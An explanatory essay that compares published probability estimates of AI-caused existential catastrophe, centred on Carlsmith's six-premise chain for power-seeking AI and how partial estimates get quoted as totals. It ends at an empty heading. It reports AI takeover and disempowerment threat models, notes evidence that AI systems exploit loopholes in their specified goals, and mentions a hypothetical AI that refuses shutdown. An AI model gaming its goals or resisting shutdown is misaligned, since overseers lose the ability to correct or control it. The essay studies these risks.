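# What single-route estimates of AI catastrophe leave out, and how to bound it

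## What a single-route estimate is

Researchers who study the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The published estimates differ enormously, partly because they do not all cover the same things. Many include only catastrophes that happen in one particular way, most often through AI systems gaining power their makers never meant them to have. Even a careful, well-argued estimate of this kind can be too low as an estimate of the total risk from AI.

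### The terms

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently and drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future. Extinction is the clearest example. Another would be if billions of people survived but permanently lost any say over their own affairs.

A route is a causal story of how AI leads to such a catastrophe. Some writers call it a pathway, scenario or threat model. For example, everyone could die by a route in which a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a pathogen, or by one in which an AI system escapes its operators' control and takes over critical infrastructure.

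An estimate's horizon is the date by which the catastrophe must happen to be counted. A probability without a horizon is hard to use, because the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is at least as high as the chance by 2050.

A single-route estimate is the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by one particular route before a stated date. The total is the probability of such a catastrophe by any route before that date. To be consistent, a person's total must be at least as high as their single-route estimate for the same event and date, but working out how much higher it should be is difficult.

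Analysts often build single-route estimates as conditional chains. They break the story into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. For example, if there is a 50% chance of a dock strike and a 40% chance that a strike would close the port, the chance that a strike closes the port is 20%. That estimate leaves out other possible causes of closure, such as a storm.

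### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard example is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written when he was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation with a large interest in AI safety. It covers power-seeking misalignment, in which AI systems gain or keep power in ways their makers did not intend. The systems it considers outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and their model of the world is good enough to represent what gaining power over people would get them.

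His horizon is 2070. The table gives his six premises in plain words, with the probability he assigned to each. The last two columns are simple arithmetic on his numbers.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above | Probability that all premises so far hold | Probability that the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
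| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52.0% | 13.0% |
| Building systems that will not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
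| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

So 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 comes to 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

Some of the inputs are better supported than others. The 65% for feasibility is his forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. On incentives, he expects planning and awareness of the wider world to be useful for many of the tasks people want done. The remaining 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems do those tasks instead.

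Most of the argument about alignment concerns the 40% on difficulty. Developers using machine learning search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, without directly choosing or understanding the objectives it ends up with, so Carlsmith thinks a perfectly safe system would be very hard to make. But the premise covers only systems that would in fact seek power in the circumstances they meet and that people would want to deploy anyway. He expects testing to expose many of these, and liability and public backlash to deter companies from deploying others.

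If the difficulty is real, he thinks somebody careless will probably deploy such a system, though earlier and smaller accidents might prompt a response first. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, and disempowering everyone is a big step beyond that, so he gives that premise only 40%.

He admits he hasn't thought much about the last premise. His 5% doubt allows for the view that a future run by AI systems might be good, for instance because sufficiently intelligent minds converge on the right goals. He finds that unconvincing. The definition is also a problem, because he borrows it from the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote of "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and deliberately left open how to measure potential. If potential means the best future still available in principle, a seemingly permanent dictatorship might not qualify, since the dictator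 could always step down. If it means the expected value of the future, then learning that the universe is smaller than astronomers had thought could count as a catastrophe. Extinction qualifies on any sensible reading, but a slow loss of control that people could in theory reverse might not.

The estimate is unstable. When Carlsmith put low and high values into all six premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Long chains of premises can also bias the estimate, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to lower the answer. He tried a version with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he deliberately kept his answers consistent with one another.

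### What the 5% counts

The 5.1% covers only worlds in which all six premises are true, but AI systems could take power even if some were false. People might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to do so. A system that lacked one of the three listed properties might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. He would add "a percentage point or two" for these cases, an adjustment he calls unprincipled. That puts his 2021 estimate for the whole power-seeking route at 6% or 7%.

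In a footnote to that adjustment, he also excludes every scenario that does not centre on misaligned power-seeking. He gives two examples, AI systems that "empower human actors in the wrong ways" and misalignment that leads to catastrophe without any bid for power, but puts no number on either. The 5% is therefore not an estimate of the total risk, though summaries such as *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* present it without this restriction.

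The 5.1% figure is a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI only for someone who accepts all six probabilities. Using Carlsmith's own pessimistic and optimistic inputs moves that bound by a factor of forty.

The last column of the table shows how much probability the chain leaves unexamined. About 95% drops out before the end, and none of it adds to the 5.1%, whatever else might go wrong in those worlds. For example, 31.2% drops out at the premise on difficulty. In those worlds, powerful systems exist, the incentives to build them are strong, and building systems that behave is not much harder than building ones that don't. Capable and largely obedient systems would presumably be common in many of these worlds, which would give a small group a promising opportunity to use them to seize a country. The group might fail, but nothing in the chain justifies putting its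 chance of success at zero.

Several routes lie wholly or partly outside the chain. Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, such as by making a biological weapon. AI-enabled human takeover is a person or small group using AI to seize lasting, unaccountable power. Structural risk is danger that arises because AI changes incentives or the balance between actors, without anyone intending the harm. For example, two rival states might end up in a war neither wanted because each feared the other's new weapons. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, and it could happen even if no AI system disobeyed an instruction. Multi-agent failure is harm from the way many AI systems interact, whether through miscoordination, conflict or collusion. An interaction route needs two or more developments together, none of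 which would cause the catastrophe alone, as when a war drives governments to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back.

Carlsmith's 5% already includes part of what other writers would classify as multi-agent failure. He counts takeovers by many AI systems that compete with each other, because he thinks what matters is whether humans have been left out. He notes that no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still disempowered. Adding a separate estimate for multi-agent failure would therefore count some catastrophes twice.

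Other writers divide the risks differently. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, starts from the two categories of the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, misuse and loss of control. She treats misaligned power-seeking as one class within loss of control, and in a footnote mentions interactions among many systems as a possible third pathway. Under her scheme, an estimate like Carlsmith's covers part of one category out of two or three.

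### Why estimate one route at all

The main attraction of a chain of premises is that other people can check the argument. They can name the step they dispute and see how changing it affects the total, which a total alone would not allow. Someone who regards the first premise as settled can raise its probability from 65% to 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%. Someone who thinks safety testing will work much better than Carlsmith expects might halve the 40% on difficulty, which lowers the product to 2.6%. Carlsmith says he offers the numbers mostly to make disagreement productive, and asks readers to hold them "very lightly".

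There was also an institutional reason for estimating a single route. The report came out of an Open Philanthropy project that examined the beliefs behind the foundation's choice of causes, although *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the post in which Carlsmith first shared it, presents the views as his own and not the foundation's. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalled that the project aimed to let a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the staff follow their view of AI, and then either agree or show them where it was wrong. A single figure for every conceivable disaster would not have let an outsider do that.

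Researchers also tend to gather evidence on one route at a time. In October 2023, Hadshar reviewed the evidence for misaligned power-seeking. She found strong empirical evidence that AI systems exploit loopholes in the goals people specify for them, but much weaker evidence that systems learn a wrong goal that happens to match the right one during training. Neither finding helps establish whether a terrorist could get useful help from a chatbot, a question that requires different experiments and experts.

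Whether a single-route estimate is enough also depends on the decision it informs. It is the right tool for a funder deciding whether to pay for research on controlling AI objectives, who needs to know how much danger comes from those objectives rather than from misuse. A government deciding how much AI risk to tolerate overall, or whether to permit a technology at all, needs the total risk, so a single-route estimate is incomplete.

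### The later figures

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10% for the same event, route and 2070 horizon. He did not update the six original probabilities, so the note does not show which premises had changed. Setting the probabilities for feasibility and incentives to 100%, with the other four unchanged, would raise the product only to 9.9%, so a belief in faster AI progress could hardly account for the change by itself.

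He explained his revision in Carlsmith (2023), *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Dividing 5% by the 65% chance that the systems get built gives about 8%, so he had been claiming to be 92% confident of safety in a world that already contained them. On reflection, he did not expect to feel nearly that calm when faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He also checked the revision against a rule of probability. If a person's beliefs are coherent, their future probability should on average equal their present one, so they can never think it more than 50% likely to double. In 2021 he should therefore have thought it less than 50% likely that his estimate would more than double, as it soon did. One such jump does not break the rule, since unlikely things happen. He said that worrying new evidence might have justified it, but also that he may simply have been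 wrong in 2021.

The wording and scope of his estimate have changed since the report. In a 2023 post, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he again gives a figure above 10%, but now for the permanent and involuntary disempowerment of humanity by AI systems outside human control within his lifetime. In November 2025, when he was leaving to join the AI developer Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies build has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. That sentence has no date or route. Most of the surrounding discussion concerns misalignment, though he also mentions AI-powered authoritarianism as a threat he cares about. The number could be a revised estimate for power-seeking AI or something closer to a total, so comparing it with the 5% of 2021 would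 not show how much more worried he had become.

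## Checking what a published estimate counts

Carlsmith described the scope of his 2021 estimate in unusual detail, so a reader can work out what it omits. Most people who give a probability of AI catastrophe explain much less, sometimes writing only a line on social media. A reader needs answers to five questions before comparing such a figure with another or treating it as a total.

1. Which event does the probability describe? It might be human extinction, a takeover by AI systems, or a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.
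2. Which routes to that event does it include?
3. By what date must the event happen?
4. Does the figure assume anything, for example that no government regulates AI?
5. Is it a best guess or a lower bound?

### The event

In an online comment in 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He also mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to literal human extinction within 300 years about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly 9% for extinction, so a reporter could truthfully attribute either 35% or 9% to him.

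Some published estimates concern much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. That financial threshold is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, which falls well short of permanent disempowerment.

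The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from experts and from people with strong forecasting records, uses a higher threshold. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, describes a question the institute asked in spring 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. Humanity would probably recover from that many deaths. A permanent worldwide dictatorship that killed few people would be an existential catastrophe but would not count. Because an existential catastrophe and one that meets the institute's threshold can each happen without the other, the probability of one does not bound the probability of the other.

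Forecasts in the institute's 2022 tournament depended heavily on how severe the event was. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) gave about a 2.1% chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.38% chance of AI causing extinction. The median AI specialist gave 12% and 3%.

Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, come closer to covering existential catastrophe as a whole. The group surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023 it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

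It is hard to put a probability on disempowerment because people disagree about what it means. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on such risks, asked attendees a similarly worded question. One respondent refused to count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's kind of human was gone. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much likelier, but was unsure that it would be bad. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time even now. The survey's median combines answers based on all these readings.

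Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, had the same trouble when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he asked whether disempowerment would include the world of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which emulated human minds run the economy, and he could see a case for either answer. He also imagined an AI system that cares about human welfare and inequality but refuses to be shut down, much like a benign dictator. Partly because of cases like that, he put the probability that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 75%, compared with Carlsmith's 95%.

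### The routes

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He put it at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 50 from other known human-made causes, and 1 in 30 from human-made causes nobody has foreseen. His total for all causes, including natural ones, was 1 in 6.

The 1 in 10 is often the only one of these figures that people remember, but it does not cover every way AI might cause a catastrophe. If someone used an AI system to design a deadly virus, the result would count under engineered pandemics, because the system would have done what its user wanted. A dictator who used obedient AI to rule forever would presumably go under other human-made risks. Ord's numbers still imply that his probability for AI-caused catastrophe by any route is at least 10% and at most his all-cause total of about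 17%.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has estimated both the probability of one route to catastrophe and the total. In 2023, after people misread some numbers he had given on a podcast, he published a list of probabilities for different bad outcomes from AI. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces the list. He put AI takeover at 22% and the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The larger figure breaks down as follows.

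| Part of Christiano's 46% | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15 |
| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter ones that eventually do | 7 |
| Most humans die for some other reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9 |
| Humanity ruins its future in another way during rapid technological change, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or "driving ourselves crazy" | 15 |

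Slightly over half of the 46% therefore comes from causes other than takeover, so quoting the 22% as Christiano's total would roughly halve his estimate of the danger. But the 46% may be too broad to serve as a total for AI. Christiano thinks AI could speed up change so much that something else kills people soon afterwards, and he wouldn't call that death "from AI". The structural routes defined earlier would include many of those cases, so his total with those routes counted lies somewhere between 22% and 46%.

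The 46% estimate also leaves out some bad futures. A commenter objected that "good" and "irreversibly messed up" do not cover every future. For example, an immortal dictator might rule for a thousand years before things improved, which would be dreadful but reversible.

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report to give their own probabilities for his six premises. One reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, gave 30% for the catastrophe Carlsmith describes happening by 2070 and about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe that AI brings about. He therefore added 5 to 10 points for everything else, far less than Christiano did. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum defined "p(doom)" as misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone and put it at 2.6%, but gave about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The ratio of the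 total to the single-route estimate ranges from about 1.2 to about 4 in these two cases, so no standard multiplier can convert one into the other.

Garfinkel's 0.4% is the easiest of the reviewers' figures to misread. His six probabilities were 30%, 80%, 15%, 50%, 30% and 75%, which multiply to 0.405%. The form limited the estimate to existential catastrophe by 2070 "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true", the same narrow scope as Carlsmith's 5%. But a public spreadsheet of the reviews lists it in a column headed "Overall ~p(doom by 2070)".

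His main disagreement with Carlsmith was over the 15% for difficulty. He doubted that a system whose trainers consistently penalised violence would end up conquering the world. He noted that a plane can easily crash, but no sensible way of making trousers produces exploding ones, and he thought it an open question which of the two AI resembles. That is a reason to lower the estimate for misaligned power-seeking, but it has little bearing on the other routes.

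Narrow definitions can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that an author can lower the estimate for misaligned AI by moving some risks into a broader category. The commenter suggested giving the broader estimate as well.

It can also be unclear which heading a route belongs under. Suppose terrorists get an AI system to design a virus that kills nearly everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had separate questions on AI and on engineered pathogens, and this case could seem to belong under either. For extinction by 2100, the median specialist gave 3% for AI and 1% for engineered pathogens. Counting every engineered pandemic under AI would therefore raise the AI figure to at most about 4%, if the two did not already overlap. For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the specialists'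 figures were 12% and 3%, so the maximum would be 15%.

The institute's 2026 question raises the same problem, because a virus designed with AI's help has more than one cause. The deaths would count as pandemic deaths if only the immediate cause matters, but as AI-caused if the test is whether they would have happened without AI. A forecaster needs to know the exact rule, and so does anyone who later adds the pandemic and AI estimates together.

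Some respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey estimated the probability that human inability to control future AI systems would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Others estimated the probability that AI advances would cause the same outcome by any route. The first probability should be no higher than the second, yet its median was 10%, against 5% for the general question. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. The likeliest explanation is that naming a mechanism made the danger easier to imagine. Whatever the cause, subtracting the first median from the second would give a negative probability for all the remaining routes.

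### The date

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly in the body but changes the period to "this decade" in the summary at the top, which shortens it from ten years to about four.

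Other figures have no date. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a time horizon in that statement. His figure is five times Hubinger's, but he might have had a century in mind.

Christiano's ten-year window begins when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. It would close in 2045 if that happened in 2035, but run past Carlsmith's 2070 horizon if that happened in 2065. To compare their figures, a reader needs a forecast of when such AI will arrive.

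Christiano's list mixes time horizons, which misled at least one careful reader. It gives a 22% chance of takeover, with no stated time limit, and an 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover, counting only deaths in the first ten years. Dividing the two suggests that he expects half of takeovers to kill most people, but the true share could be higher because the 11% leaves out later deaths.

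In September 2026 Christiano gave no percentage. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This sounds more urgent than the 2023 list, but "meaningful" could mean 5% or 30%.

Changing the time horizon sometimes makes no visible difference to an estimate. AI Impacts asked some of its 2023 respondents a version of the extinction question that added the words "within the next 100 years". IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported 5% for both versions, though it called this median a mean. Researchers may think nearly all the danger falls in this century, but it is at least as likely that many of them had no precise horizon in mind.

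### The conditions

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70%, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone who thought that assumption had a 50% chance of holding would get 35% from those worlds, and would then have to add the risk from worlds where governments or companies did act. Williams's 70% can help a policymaker judge the risk of inaction, but it isn't his forecast of what will happen.

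Christiano's 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build allows for the efforts he expects people to make to avoid it. With no such effort, he would put it at about 50%, and if nobody made any effort into the indefinite future, he thought eventual takeover would be perhaps 80–90% likely. He admitted that "no effort" is hard to define, since companies have commercial reasons to stop their products misbehaving. Ord's 1 in 10 also takes humanity's likely response into account.

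The experts in the Delphi study rated each of 24 risks under two sets of assumptions. Under business as usual, 18 passed the 10% mark. Under what the researchers called pragmatic mitigations, only five did, including weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power.

A word or two in a question can also add a condition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard, taken before the event began. The survey adapted the AI Impacts question, adding a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI. The mean answer was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered the original. The added word may have raised the answers, but the paper also lists two other possible reasons: people who attend a talk on AI risk are hardly typical, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

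A cleaner comparison comes from 2023, when the forecasting company Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report, and the same group estimated two different risks. Their overall probability for his chain by 2070 was 1%. They gave a 6% probability to catastrophe from out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. They thought AGI by 2070 was 40% likely, so those scenarios alone contribute about 2.4% to the unconditional risk by 2200. The 1% and 6% are consistent because the 6% covers a longer period and assumes that AGI arrives by 2070.

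### Best guess or lower bound

A figure with a "greater than" sign, like Hubinger's, is explicitly a lower bound. So is the one Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave in his review of Carlsmith's report. He multiplied his own shorter chain of probabilities, 85%, 95% and 95%, to get about 77%, and wrote "more than 77%".

When a chain has no such sign, readers can check it by multiplying the premises' probabilities and comparing the product with the stated answer. Lifland's premises give 30%, which is what he reported. Daniel Kokotajlo's give about 44%, but he reported 65% overall. He was one of the reviewers who worried that multiplying many stages pulls an estimate down, and he may also have counted scenarios outside the six premises. His 65% is therefore closer to a best guess for the whole power-seeking route than Garfinkel's 0.4%, which is only the product of the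 premises.

The same check doesn't work for group medians. Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers to the six premises (80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%) gives 0.2%, a fifth of their stated 1%. The gap doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake. The person with the median answer on one premise may be far from the median on the next, so the product of the medians need not match the median of the products.

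Even a best guess may be rough. Christiano said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another, and that readers should treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". A difference of a few points between his list and someone else's is therefore not meaningful.

### The estimates side by side

The last column compares each figure with the total, which is the same person's or group's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by any route, over the same time horizon and under the same conditions.

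| Estimate | Event | Routes included | Horizon | Conditions | Figure | Compared with the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Unaligned AI | About 2120 | Expected human response | 10% | Lower bound |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | Power-seeking AI, all six premises true | 2070 | None | 5% | Lower bound |
| Garfinkel, reviewing Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe | As Carlsmith | 2070 | None | 0.4% | Lower bound |
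| Lifland, reviewing Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe | As Carlsmith; then any AI route | 2070 | None | 30%; 35–40% | Lower bound; total |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | AI, with AI-aided pandemics a borderline case | 2100 | None | 0.38% | Lower bound |
| Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction | As above | 2100 | None | 3% | Lower bound |
| Superforecasters reviewing Carlsmith, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | As Carlsmith | 2070 | None | 1% | Lower bound |
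| The same superforecasters | Existential catastrophe | Out-of-control AGI | 2200 | AGI by 2070 | 6% | Lower bound |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | Takeover | None stated | Expected human response | 22% | Lower bound, if takeover is a catastrophe |
| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversibly bad future | Any, including some he would not call "from AI" | Ten years after powerful AI | Expected human response | 46% | Probably above it |
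| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Any AI route | None | None | Median 5% | Close to it |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Failure to control AI | None | None | Median 10% | Should be below it |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion lost, for example | 24 risks, each rated alone | 2030 | Business as usual | Over 10% for 18 risks | Different event |
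| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any cause, AI or not | 2100 | None | Median 25% | Upper bound |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Any AI route | About 2036 | None | Over 10% | Lower bound |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | AI | None | None | About 50% | Lower bound |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction | AI | 2029 | No regulation or slowdown | 70% | Lower bound on a conditional total |

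Differences in scope explain only some of the spread. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report all considered much the same event by 2070, and their estimates ran from the philosopher David Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's figure above 77%. Thorstad gave the difficulty premise 0.1% and permanent disempowerment 0.5%. Clearer definitions would not reconcile his estimate with Soares's, because the two disagree about AI itself.

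### The people who answered

In 2023, AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses (15%). The organisers found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is some evidence that the sample wasn't made up mostly of worried people. IFLScience reported that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a more than 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment, depending on the question's wording. When the survey instead asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humans, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey framed the extinction question.

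AI Impacts published the fourth wave, run in 2024, in September 2026. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey, probably the same one, in which the quartiles for extinction or extreme disempowerment were 1%, 10% and 25%. The median was 5% in 2023, but we can safely infer that concern doubled only if the wording was the same, since two wordings in 2023 produced medians of 5% and 10%.

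The Summit on Existential Security had a very different group of respondents. Its published results come from the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, their mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Nine respondents (15%) answered 70% or more.

The question did not name a cause, so the answers could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic with no AI involved, even though most of the attendees work on AI or think about it a great deal. One respondent thought most of the risk came from effects further downstream of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Each answer is therefore an upper bound on that respondent's estimate of the risk caused by AI.

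Several commenters objected to how the organisers chose the group. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a cluster of views, given them memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled them, and presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. That commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another listed schools of thought that a fair sample would need, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of those schools were decently represented. A third critic noted that people who worry about AI's present harms, or who expect AGI to take a long time, rarely go to a summit on existential security.

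An organiser accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk. He disputed how much the memos influenced attendees, since the site soon ranked the memos by attendees' votes and many attendees had probably answered before reading them. The memos matter more to another result, that 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled human takeover, a recommendation in several of the popular memos. The 25% is more sensitive to how the organisers chose their guests, because somebody who puts existential risk at 1% has little reason to attend.

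## How partial estimates come to be quoted as totals

Near the start of his report, Carlsmith wrote that he was examining "a very specific type of worry" and that there were many other ways to worry about existential catastrophes from AI. Other writers still quoted his 5% estimate as the total existential risk from AI. Most of them had read him closely, and some correctly described the scope of his argument elsewhere on the same page.

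### The missing qualifier

In his abstract, Carlsmith put the chance "that an existential catastrophe of this kind will occur by 2070" at about 5%. "Of this kind" refers to the six premises he has just listed. Anyone who quotes the figure without them has to describe the catastrophe some other way, and the shortest way is "from AI", which makes a partial estimate look like a total.

An Effective Altruism Forum summary of the report presents its partial estimate as a total. The summary's author wrote that advanced AI "has a roughly 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070". Later, the author put new probabilities on the six premises, multiplied them to get about 14%, and correctly called the result the probability of catastrophe "from misaligned, power-seeking AI".

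Martin and Ward, in *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, a workshop poster from Imperial College London, presented the result of Carlsmith's multiplication as "an overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 due to AI of 5%". They also shortened his premises in ways that made them broader, but kept his probabilities. His second premise concerns incentives to build the particular kind of system he had defined, which the poster shortened to "strong incentives to build and deploy AI systems". Companies already have those incentives, so the 80% that Carlsmith gave his own premise is far too low for the poster's version. His fourth premise requires AI systems to seek power, while the poster requires only that they fail in unintended and high-impact ways.

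Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) were more careful, but one of their sentences is still easy to misuse. Reviewing the main arguments for catastrophic risk in *Artificial Intelligence*, they cited Carlsmith's revised figure as an estimate that "an AI catastrophe is >10% likely by 2070". They begin that paragraph by limiting it to the sources of risk they discuss. Their introduction sets aside human error and malicious misuse, adding that they don't mean those risks are smaller. The sentence is accurate in context, but if someone copied it into a slide on its own, it would look like an estimate for all AI catastrophes.

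Soares also left out the route in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where he agreed with Carlsmith that there is "at least a 5% chance of catastrophic risk from AI by 2070". His claim still holds because of the words "at least", since anyone who gives one route 5% must give all the routes together at least 5%. But the wording makes Carlsmith sound surer than he was, as his central figure sometimes fell as low as 1%.

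### Different events in one column

Journalists and researchers often use "p(doom)" as shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Wikipedia's article on the term has a table of values for nearly forty people. The entries below are from that table, with a description of what each person was estimating. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy.

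| Person | Figure in the table | What the figure described |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 50% | Humanity irreversibly ruining its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within about a century |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction from AI within ten years |
| Bengio | 20% | A catastrophic outcome, whether AI systems or people turn the technology against humanity |
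| Karnofsky | 10–90% | The range of odds on AI takeover that he considers reasonable, supposing very powerful AI arrives soon |

Karnofsky gave his range to say that he had little sympathy for anyone whose probability fell outside it, not as an estimate. Wikipedia's editors warn that people have different outcomes in mind, and they explain four of these five entries in footnotes, though not Ord's. A journalist who copies only the column of figures omits the footnotes. Christiano then looks five times as worried as Ord, although his 22% for AI takeover is a closer match to Ord's 10% and only about twice as high.

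In September 2026, Axios warned in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. It then listed estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, without saying which meaning each man had in mind. Hinton's own impression is above 50%, but he lowers it to 10–20% after considering everything else, including what other people think.

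Specialists also confuse estimates of different events. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Ryan Carey wrote that Carlsmith, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, a 2008 survey and Karnofsky were "all at about a 3% estimate of AI risk", compared with about 30% among AI safety researchers. He attributed the gap to bias. He thought people in the low group gave low numbers to protect their reputations, and people in the high group had chosen the field because they were worried.

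But the four low figures measure different things. Carlsmith's was for the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. 80,000 Hours estimated the chance of any severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century, and the survey's figure was for extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100. The Karnofsky figures another commenter had quoted were minimum probabilities that "transformative AI" would arrive within twenty years, not estimates of risk. Bias may well explain much of a tenfold gap, but Carey couldn't tell how much by comparing figures for different events.

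### From "5% this way" to "95% safe"

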